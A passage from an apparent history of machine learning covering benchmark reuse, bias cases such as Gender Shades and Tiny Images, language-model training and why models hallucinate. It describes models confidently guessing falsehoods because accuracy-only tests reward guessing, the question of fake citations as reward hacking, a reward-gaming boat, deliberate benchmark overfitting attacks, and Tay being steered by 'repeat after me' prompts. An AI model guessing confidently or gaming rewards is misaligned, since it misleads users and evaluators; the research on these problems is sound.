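| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse, but the ranking hardly changed. If reuse had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had years to adapt to the old pictures. Instead, AlexNet lost 12.5 percentage points and the best model lost 10.7.

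The new pictures seem to have been harder. Workers had judged whether each candidate matched its label, and Recht and colleagues built a second test from the pictures that most workers accepted. Accuracy on that test was about 2 points higher than on the original. For the main test, they had tried to match the original pictures' share of acceptances, but in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that the matching was flawed because of Galton's regression to the mean. Each share came from a small number of workers and so was partly luck. The candidates from Flickr matched their labels less well on average than the original pictures did, so a high share among them was more likely to be due to luck. After Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

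MNIST allowed a cleaner check, because its makers had prepared 60,000 test digits and released only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the missing 50,000 from NIST's files. A network similar to LeNet-5 got 0.82% of the released digits wrong and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. Methods that did best on the released digits were again usually best, or nearly so, on the reconstructed ones.

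Yadav and Bottou explain why rankings last longer than scores. Suppose one program misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and another misreads 170. Taken separately, each error rate is uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between them. But both programs were tested on the same digits. If only the first program misreads 40 of them and only the second misreads 10 others, the comparison depends only on those 50 digits, and a split of 40 to 10 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The conclusion would hold even if this were one of about 4,500 such comparisons.

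Researchers' habits probably help as well. They rarely submit random guesses, their models tend to make similar mistakes, and they usually publish only a clear improvement on the previous best. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the last of these protections weakens when a test reports several scores, because a model can then be best in many different ways. They attacked four collections of tests for language models by submitting random combinations of two existing models and merging those combinations according to the published results. The merged model came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only new records in a single overall score, and in 95% when the attacker saw scores for each task. The attacks were deliberate, and the study does not establish how often ordinary development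 has the same effect.

Because language models train on text from the web, evaluators do not know what data a model was trained on, as Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A weaker model may score higher than a stronger one because it was trained on material close to the test.

### Google Photos and the cost of a mistake

The replications suggest that progress on ImageNet was real, but they are much less informative about which mistakes remained, because a single score counts all mistakes equally. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologized and removed the label. One of its engineers, Yonatan Zunger, said that the program had earlier confused white people with dogs and seals.

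A common and plausible explanation is that the training pictures included too few Black people, but Google did not publish an analysis that would confirm it. Even if the program had confused people of every race with animals equally often, the mistake would have caused far more offence when the people were Black, because racists have long used that comparison as an insult. A set of labelled photographs does not record that history. A designer using Chow's method could account for it by assigning that one confusion an enormous loss, but would have had to anticipate the mistake.

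Google's remedy worked like an extreme version of such a loss. In 2018 *Wired* tested the service with thousands of animal pictures and found that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing, although it could find many other animals. In 2023 the *New York Times* found that searches for gorillas still returned nothing. Blocking a word reliably prevents the insult but does not correct the recognition error.

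### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru looked for differences between groups systematically. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they assembled 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and classified them by sex and skin type. The error rates were as follows:

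| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

On a collection with few darker-skinned women, the results for them would barely affect the overall results. Separating the results only by sex or only by skin type would also have hidden how badly the programs did on people in both disadvantaged groups.

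Microsoft said it was working on the problem, and IBM announced a new version with a much lower error rate. Face++ did not reply. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year. For darker-skinned women, the error rate had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4%. This suggests that publicity led the companies named in the first study to improve their programs. But the second test used the same 1,270 portraits, so part of the improvement might not carry over to other faces.

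Amazon objected that police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. The tasks do differ, but when NIST tested face recognition programs in 2019, it found that many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some groups than in others.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

A collection can also do harm through its labels. Tiny Images, from 2006, had nearly 80 million pictures that a program had gathered by searching the web for nouns from WordNet. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the nouns included racist and sexist slurs, and that photographs of people were filed under them. The collection's creators had not checked the list of nouns. One of them, Antonio Torralba, had measured the biases of other collections. The creators withdrew Tiny Images and asked others to delete their copies. They did not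 try to repair it because it was too large to inspect and its pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were often too small for people to recognize. CIFAR-10, a popular test set of 60,000 labelled pictures selected from Tiny Images, stayed in use.

### Face recognition in 2025

The best face-recognition programs now make very few errors on good photographs. In a NIST test reported in 2025, a program from the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% when searching pictures of 12 million people.

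In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the face recognition program that police used to search their national database of photographs. The laboratory measured how often the program returned a match for someone who was not in the database. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant difference between groups in independent tests.

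## Predicting the next word

ImageNet's makers had to pay people to check the labels on their pictures. Training a program to predict the next word of a text doesn't require people to label anything, because the next word in the text serves as the label.

### Markov's vowels and Shannon's guesses

The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov counted letters to win an argument about free will. Hayes (2013) recounts in *First Links in the Markov Chain* that his rival Pavel Nekrasov had noticed that crime figures settle to steady averages. Nekrasov believed that only independent events do this, and concluded that the people behind the figures must be acting freely. Starting in 1906, Markov proved that averages can settle even when each event depends on the one before. In January 1913 he presented a real example, using the first 20,000 letters of Alexander Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*.

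Markov found 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants. If each letter were independent of its neighbour, there would be about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels, but he counted only 1,104. The next letter was a vowel 13% of the time after a vowel and 66% of the time after a consonant. For comparison, he wrote the text in rows and read it down the columns, which separated neighbouring letters, as Link describes in *Traces of the Mouth*.

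The American engineer Claude Shannon used the same idea to produce text in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He opened a book at random and wrote down a word. He then turned to another page, read until he met that word again, wrote down the word after it, and repeated the procedure with the new word. One stretch of the result, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", is almost English, even though each word depends only on the one before it.

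Shannon measured the uncertainty about the next letter in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible letter. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a choice among 26 equally likely letters has 4.70 bits. Taking into account how often each letter occurs in English lowers this to 4.14 bits, and knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56 bits.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked people to guess text because they know a great deal about English, and nobody had tables of letter frequencies for long stretches of text. One reader guessed a passage letter by letter, learning the right answer after each guess, and got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. In another experiment, the reader knew the 100 preceding letters and was right on the first guess in 80 of 100 cases. With no preceding letters, the best guess is a space, which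 is right 18% of the time. Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English has only about 1 bit of uncertainty per letter when a reader takes long stretches of preceding text into account.

### A table from three sentences

Shannon's method with the book amounts to sampling from a table of word pairs. Take this text:

The cat sat on the mat. The dog sat on the rug. The cat saw the dog.

Counting the full stop as a word, the table is:

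| Word | What came next |
| --- | --- |
| the | cat 2, dog 2, mat 1, rug 1 |
| cat | sat 1, saw 1 |
| dog | sat 1, full stop 1 |
| sat | on 2 |
| on | the 2 |
| saw | the 1 |
| mat | full stop 1 |
| rug | full stop 1 |

Every sentence starts with "the", so the probability of "The dog sat on the mat" is the product of the later steps:

2/6 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/6 × 1 = 1/36

The table has produced a grammatical sentence that was not in the text and is false, since the dog sat on the rug. "The dog sat on the rug" has the same probability, 1/36, because the table records which words follow which, not who sat where.

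"The dog saw the cat" has a probability of zero, because "saw" never followed "dog". One remedy is to add 1 to every count. Nine different words could follow "dog", so the probability of "saw" becomes (0 + 1)/(2 + 9), or 1/11. But the probability of "sat", which followed "dog" once, falls from 1/2 to 2/11, and the seven words that never followed "dog" now have a combined probability of 7/11. With a vocabulary of thousands of words, this distortion would be much worse.

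### IBM's speech recognizer

Next-word tables became an engineering tool in the 1970s at IBM, where Fred Jelinek's group worked on turning speech into text. Many words sound alike, so the group combined two probabilities and chose the words W that make this product largest:

P(W) × P(sound | W)

The first factor measures how likely the words are as English, and the second measures how well they fit the sound. "Right" and "write" fit the sound equally well, but a table built from ordinary text gives "right" a much higher probability after "turn", so the program can choose "right" without any rules of grammar.

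Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer dealt with unseen pairs by blending tables. If the pair table counts for 0.8 and the overall frequency of each word for 0.2, the probability of "saw" after "dog" is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/20 = 0.01

because "saw" is one of the 20 words in the text. The probability of "sat" is 0.42, much closer to the original 1/2. They set the proportions of the blend on text they had kept out of the counts.

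IBM usually predicted each word from the previous two, using a table of three-word sequences, and adding more text did not fill the table's gaps. In *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language* (1992), Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM counted the three-word sequences in about 366 million words of text. Nearly 54 million of those sequences occurred exactly once. A formula that goes back to the codebreaker Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. That share was 14.7%, so about one in seven three-word sequences in new text would be missing from the table.

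A two-word memory is also too short. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He", which should continue with "his mind". Both beginnings end in "out of", so the table gives the same prediction for both. If they are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Remembering more words would help, but the amount of text needed grows exponentially with the number of words remembered.

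### Replacing counts with a network

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal gave each word a list of 30 to 100 adjustable numbers. A network with a hidden layer took the lists of the last few words and produced a probability for every possible next word. Backpropagation adjusted the lists along with the network's other weights. Words that occur in similar places, such as "cat" and "dog", ended up with similar lists, so the network could apply what it learned from a sentence about one to the other, whereas a pair table needs separate examples of each.

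Researchers compare such models by perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty. On a collection of about a million words, the network had a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best method based on counts.

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program whose purpose was to produce these lists of numbers. It dropped the hidden layer and learned to predict which words occur near each other. Training made the lists for neighbouring words more similar and the lists for randomly paired words less similar. The method was fast enough to train on about 100 billion words of news, and Google published the resulting lists, each with 300 numbers, for three million words and phrases. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

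### Gendered analogies

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for biased associations in Google's published lists. Their program searched for pairs of words that differ in about the same direction as "she" and "he". Ten online workers judged each of the 150 closest matches. At least half considered 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

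The title's analogy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the usual analogy programs refuse to return any of the words in the question. An invented example with two numbers per word shows what this does:

man = (0, 1), woman = (0.4, 1), doctor = (0, 5), nurse = (1, 4.6)

doctor − man + woman = (0.4, 5)

This point is 0.40 from "doctor" and 0.72 from "nurse". The natural answer is that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor, but a program that has to exclude "doctor" answers "nurse". Malvina Nissim and colleagues made this criticism in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020). The famous royal example also depends on this exclusion, since the word nearest to "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is usually "king" itself. Bolukbasi's search worked differently, but it also could return only pairs of different words.

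Nissim and colleagues did not doubt that the lists contain human biases, and other measurements show these biases without forbidding any answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.51 between how far each occupation lay towards "she" or "he" and how stereotyped people judged it to be.

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a broader test in *Science* in 2017. They took the idea from the implicit association test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and usually respond faster when the words that share a key seem to belong together. Caliskan and colleagues replaced response time with similarity between lists. For each word w they calculated

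s(w) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

They then compared the average s of two groups, such as flowers and insects, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of s. The lists came from 840 billion words of web text. These are three of the results:

| Groups | Associated with | Effect in people | Effect in word lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
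| Flowers and insects | pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names | pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's and women's names | career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |

The effects run in the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable because one column measures variation between people and the other measures variation between words. In a further test of 50 occupations, each job's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job. The lists therefore contained accurate information about the labour market as well as prejudice about names. Accurate information can still do harm if an employer uses the lists to rank applicants, since a woman applying to be an engineer would lose points because few engineers are women.

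Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to repair the lists by removing the "she" to "he" direction from words that should be neutral, which cut the share of stereotyped pairs from 19% to 6%. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either sex and sorted their repaired lists into two clusters by similarity. The clusters still matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words. "Nurse" was no longer close to "she" but was still close to other stereotypically female words.

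### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and two messaging services. The company said it had built Tay from public data and material by its staff, including improvisational comedians, and that Tay would get smarter as people talked to it. Within hours, users were getting Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and some of them were organizing on the message board 4chan. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and some 96,000 posts.

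Two days after the release, Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division, apologized. He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that the company had made a "critical oversight" in not preparing for it. He added that Microsoft had tested Tay with many kinds of users and had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China, with about 40 million users.

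Many of Tay's worst posts involved no learning. A user could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever followed. This was deliberate misuse of a badly designed feature. Other offensive posts were replies to ordinary questions, including one that linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler. Microsoft never published enough about Tay's design to show whether these came from what users had taught it that day or from the public data Microsoft started with. The popular account, in which Twitter users made a harmless program racist in a day, therefore goes further than the evidence. Microsoft was still responsible for letting strangers write posts under its name without an adequate filter.

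### How a large language model is trained

Large language models still begin with next-word prediction, though developers then adjust them in other ways. The usual steps are:

1. A program splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. A network called a transformer reads a stretch of tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. To do so, it combines the lists of numbers for the earlier tokens, with weights that depend on what those tokens are, so it can connect "her mind" with a "She" many words back.
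3. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. For p = 1/6 the loss is 1.79, and for p = 1/2 it is 0.69. Backpropagation changes the weights to reduce it. Developers call this stage pretraining.
4. People write good answers to sample requests, and the network trains on those.
5. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score.
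6. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers also use rewards that need no raters, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum comes out right.

To answer a question, the finished model chooses a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

In step 5, if the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

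1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point corresponds to 73%. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights that had gone through these later steps to those of a model with 175 billion weights that had not. On tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, the adjusted models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for models without these steps.

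Human ratings are a proxy too. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters also prefer answers that agree with them.

### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call such confident false statements hallucinations. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe them as an "unintended outcome" of how developers train and test models.

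Their argument begins with pretraining and holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthdays, 200 of which appear only once. By Turing's formula, about 200 of the next 1,000 birthdays in similar text would belong to people who were not in the training text. A model that has learned the form of such sentences will complete them with a date, and for these people the date will be right about once in 365 tries. So the model will be wrong on about 20% of birthdays. It would do much better on the capitals of countries, which appear constantly in the text.

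The general result compares producing text with judging it. Imagine a test that contains true statements and random false ones in equal numbers. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of wrong judgments) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. For a birthday that was not in the text, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The model's judgments are no better than coin flips, so the share of wrong judgments is 1/2 and the bound is 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99% minus δ.

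The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the text. Pretraining makes δ small. If the model gave its accepted statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down a little would lower the loss, so training would make that change. A program that answers a few questions from a list and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, but it is a very poor model of how people write. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucinations inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining.

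The later steps could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of success is worth more than no answer. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose to announce a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, so a guess that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of

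0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and the model does better to abstain.

The 2026 article also tried a simple remedy on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice and gave its answer only if the two agreed. The shares of right and wrong answers, worked out from the published scores, were:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with remedy | Wrong with remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
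| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but a ranking by accuracy would have put every company that adopted it at a disadvantage. Telling the models the scoring rule was not enough by itself. Even when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models without the remedy scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

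### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the cause is the transformer itself. They argue that it must produce some continuation, models associations between words and not the world, and cannot detect when it lacks a fact. In their view, better scoring can change the style of the answers, but only an outside check can remove the underlying fault. They report that their own system, which checks each claim against a database and blocks those that fail, prevented all false answers.

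That experiment shows that an outside check works where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a transformer can learn to abstain by producing the words "I don't know" as a pattern, but they doubt that it can learn when to do so. However, larger models can estimate fairly well which of their answers to multiple-choice questions are right, and training could build on that ability.

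Another objection comes from a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match a computable truth on every possible input. The proof is compatible with Kalai's view, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch as a hallucination, including an abstention, although users have reason to care whether a model gives a wrong date or none.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, but did not run an experiment that separates them. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model lacks the knowledge in both cases, but an honest reply to each would be different.

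### How much models differ

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. These are some of the rates it has reported:

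| Model | Reported | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the rest. But the rate depends only on questions a model fails, so dropping easy ones should change it little. In about a year, Google's models went from guessing almost every time to almost never guessing. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the architecture forces a model to make something up. It fits the view that training determines whether a model guesses, though Google has not shown that a change in scoring caused the drop.

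A model with a low rate can still give unreliable answers. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 150 wrong and declines 150 has a rate of 50%, and 18% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that gets 200 right, gets 80 wrong and declines 720 has a rate of only 10%, but 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. Earlier in 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, 1%, because it declined nearly every question it could not answer.

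## How histories choose the field's ancestors and its cautionary tales

Histories of a field tend to begin with whatever resembles its current methods. According to Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022, revised December 2025), a history of AI written in the 1980s would have emphasized theorem proving and expert systems, which apply hand-written rules. One from the early 2000s would have given more space to support vector machines, decision trees and probability. One written now has to emphasize deep neural networks, because the most famous commercial products depend on them.

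### Four starting points

According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020), a popular book about machine learning and its failures, opens in 1935 with twelve-year-old Walter Pitts hiding from bullies in a Detroit library, where he finds errors in a work on logic. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Christian credits Pitts and McCulloch with inventing the idea of a neural network, and AlexNet with setting off the deep learning revolution.

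A history that follows this neural line can readily show how ideas have passed between the study of brains and the design of machines. Christian's favourite example is temporal difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions, much as Samuel's checkers program did. If a forecaster says on Monday that Friday has an 80% chance of rain, and on Tuesday lowers the figure to 60%, Monday's forecast can be corrected without waiting for Friday. Neuroscientists had noticed that a monkey's dopamine cells fired when it found food, but stopped once it had come to expect the food, even if it was still hungry. Peter Dayan and his colleagues, who knew the mathematics of reinforcement learning, recognized that the cells were signalling a change in the expected reward. A history that began with Halley's table of deaths would have little reason to include this discovery.

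Wiggins and Jones (2023), in *How Data Happened*, begin with governments counting their people, the activity that gave statistics its name. Tracing the field from there explains why anyone wanted to predict human behaviour and who paid for it. In Hendrix's *A History of Data from the Age of Reason to the Age of Algorithms* (2023), an interview with the two, Wiggins gives the example of Charles Spearman, who found that a single number describes a student's grades in different subjects fairly well. That finding was sound, but Spearman then treated the number as a real quantity in the brain, general intelligence. Wiggins objects that expressing a view of the world in the latest mathematics does nothing to prove it.

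Jones applies the same approach to ChatGPT. In his account, it required programmers, but also lax privacy rules, investors willing to cover enormous costs, and a great deal of underpaid labour. Those conditions help explain how a company could build ChatGPT, but not why a transformer predicts words better than a table of word pairs.

Mendon-Plasek starts with the pattern recognition of the 1950s, the source of much of the field's working vocabulary. In 1962, two engineers described how a machine could learn from labelled observations, and by 1964 researchers were contrasting this "supervised" learning with learning from unlabelled data. Starting there also explains why people thought a machine for reading letters could help to judge people. Researchers had turned both tasks into the same problem, sorting cases into categories that a person had already applied to examples.

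Mendon-Plasek objects to histories that treat the fortunes of neural networks as those of the whole field. Such histories suggest that little happened from the mid-1950s to the late 1970s, although researchers worked on fingerprints, speech and electrocardiograms throughout the 1960s. The objection is fair, but much of that work was far from practical use. Commercial reading machines in 1968 still compared each character with a fixed template. J. Rabinow, who worked on such machines, wrote that year that nobody had ever asked for one that programmed itself, "not even semi-seriously". A history centred on pattern recognition also explains little about programs that learn from rewards.

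### Was least squares a neural network?

Schmidhuber goes back furthest. He traces today's networks to the chain rule, which Leibniz published in 1676, and calls Legendre's least squares of 1805 the first neural network. The mathematical half of the second claim is correct. The line fitted earlier to three points was

prediction = 1.5 × x + 0.33

The line y = 1.5x + 0.33 can be drawn as a network with one input unit that holds x, a second that always holds 1, and an output unit that adds them up with weights of 1.5 and 0.33. Willamette University's course page *Linear Regression* teaches the same equivalence. This is useful because what people have learned about fitted lines, such as the danger of predicting far from the data, is a good first guide to networks.

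The historical half is weaker because two methods can share their arithmetic without one having led to the other. Schmidhuber himself is astonished that network researchers in the mid-1900s, including Rosenblatt, seemed unaware that least squares was an earlier neural network. Rosenblatt probably knew least squares as a statistical method, but if he did not build on it, it was not the perceptron's ancestor in any ordinary sense. The adaline is a better link because Widrow and Hoff's rule for training it applies least squares to one case at a time.

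The 2025 revision also makes bolder claims than the original. In 2022, Schmidhuber called Gauss's recovery of Ceres "perhaps" the first famous example of pattern recognition through shallow learning, meaning learning without hidden layers. The revision drops the "perhaps" and credits a neural network. The recovery of Ceres is a poor example of a neural network because an orbit is not a weighted sum and Gauss's calculation did not require least squares.

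Schmidhuber's history is more valuable on the 1960s. He reports that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Ukraine, had a general method for training networks with many layers by 1965. They added one layer at a time, fitted it by regression, and used separate data to decide which units to remove. A 1971 paper described a network with eight layers. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari and a student trained a network with two adjustable layers to distinguish classes that no straight line could separate. The usual history of neural networks follows American laboratories, where Widrow gave up because he had no method for training many layers. If Schmidhuber is right, such methods existed but the Americans didn't know about them, and the field was not simply waiting for backpropagation.

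Another claim in the revision is that the brain did not inspire modern networks. Dobson, in *Early Machine Learning and Artificial Animal Intelligences* (2024), gives good reasons to doubt that claim. Rosenblatt called a perceptron "first and foremost a brain model", and later networks for images drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from cats' brains. But Dobson also casts doubt on the first step in Christian's lineage, from McCulloch and Pitts to Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt owed more to Hebb's psychology than to McCulloch and Pitts. He considered their type of network biologically improbable and far too large for what it did.

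These lines of ancestry also overlap. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, who had befriended Pitts when both were teenagers, published a famous study of the frog's eye with Pitts, McCulloch and Humberto Maturana. According to Dobson, the four were responding partly to the machine learning experiments of Selfridge, the first figure in Mendon-Plasek's account. Selfridge had been Wiener's assistant and had copyedited a draft of *Cybernetics*.

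Textbooks often merge the field's separate origins into a single ancestry. Zhang and colleagues cover Gauss, Fisher and Hebb together in a short section on roots and credit Gauss with inventing "the least mean squares algorithm". Engineers use that name for Widrow and Hoff's 1960 rule, and Legendre was the first to publish least squares. This does little harm to students who use the method, but it gives them a false idea of how the method developed.

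### Which failures each history features

One might expect a history of artificial neurons to feature machines that misperceive, and a history of statistics to feature people who receive unfair scores. The four accounts fit this only in part:

| Account | Early ancestor | Failures it features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christian | McCulloch and Pitts | Unrepresentative pictures, biased résumé screening, bail and parole scores, misdirected rewards |
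| Wiggins and Jones | State statistics | Skull measurement, intelligence scores, eugenics, concentrations of data |
| Mendon-Plasek | Selfridge and Dinneen | Results nobody could compare, a biased filter for comments |
| Schmidhuber | Leibniz and Legendre | Inventors who did not get credit |

Christian's first chapter is about image recognition and his second is about criminal justice, as a review from Hofstra University (2025) describes. He told Wiblin and Harris in a podcast interview that a parole formula with six weights and a language model with 100 billion are "kind of the same project". When he began the book in 2016, one group of researchers worried about the long-term dangers of AI and another about unfairness in existing systems. He wanted to show that the two groups shared a problem, so he needed failures of both kinds. This purpose explains his selection of cautionary tales better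 than his choice of ancestor does.

Wiggins and Jones openly worked backwards. Wiggins told Hendrix that they put present-day concerns first to show where the history would lead. They began with algorithms that reproduce old inequalities and looked for precedents, and Quetelet and Galton supply many. Stevenson and Cox do something similar in their 2026 article on parole prediction, which traces today's risk scores to eugenics.

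Historians who take this approach find connections that a technical history would miss, but they can also define failure too broadly. Wiggins and Jones discuss the Tuskegee study, in which the US government withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for 40 years. It belongs in a history of research ethics because the scandal led to the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out principles for research on people. But officials withheld the treatment deliberately, so the study is not an example of a formula with an unintended outcome.

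Mendon-Plasek also opens with a recent failure. In 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw released Perspective, a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment "toxic". Paid workers had rated more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and a network learned to reproduce their ratings. The network gave higher toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "woman", "black" or "gay", because those words were common in the abusive comments in its training data. The developers added harmless comments containing the same words and retrained the network, which fixed the problem they had found.

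Perspective suits a history of pattern recognition because a word's meaning depends on its context. In the 1960s Donald MacKay argued that a pattern is always a pattern for some user with a particular task, and researchers then considered it a virtue to restrict a machine to one narrow use. MacKay's idea explains many failures, such as those that occur when people apply a formula to cases unlike those in its training data. It is less useful for explaining a boat that circles a lagoon to collect points, because the program was doing exactly the task it had trained on.

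None of the 22 sections in Schmidhuber's table of contents is about harm. He is concerned with a different injustice, the failure to credit inventors. He acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, since he features his own team's work prominently, but considers it his duty to record what he knows. Readers can check his dates and citations whatever his motives, but his judgments of importance need more caution, because he measures an invention's importance partly by how much later work, including his own, depends on it.

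### Calling older programs AI

The AI Incident Database lists the St George's admissions program as an AI system, although Franglen wrote its rules by hand. Including it is useful because someone designing an admissions model today can learn from the case.

The label also obscures a difference in how these programs can be repaired. A programmer can find and delete a 15-point penalty written into the code, but a learned penalty may be spread over many weights and several features. Retrospective labels also distort counts of early "AI incidents", because the number depends on which old programs someone has decided to relabel.

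*An introduction to the history of AI*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, accepts a very broad use of the term. It rejects the idea that AI began with Alan Turing in 1950 or at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and asks why people group such different systems under one name. It acknowledges that hand-written rules and trained networks have little in common on the surface, but argues that a long history of managing people, which it dates from the 1500s, connects them. St George's fits this definition easily, since Franglen wanted to save assessors' time and make their decisions consistent. But a paper form with a points system would fit too, so the definition can't be used to identify what the computer contributed.

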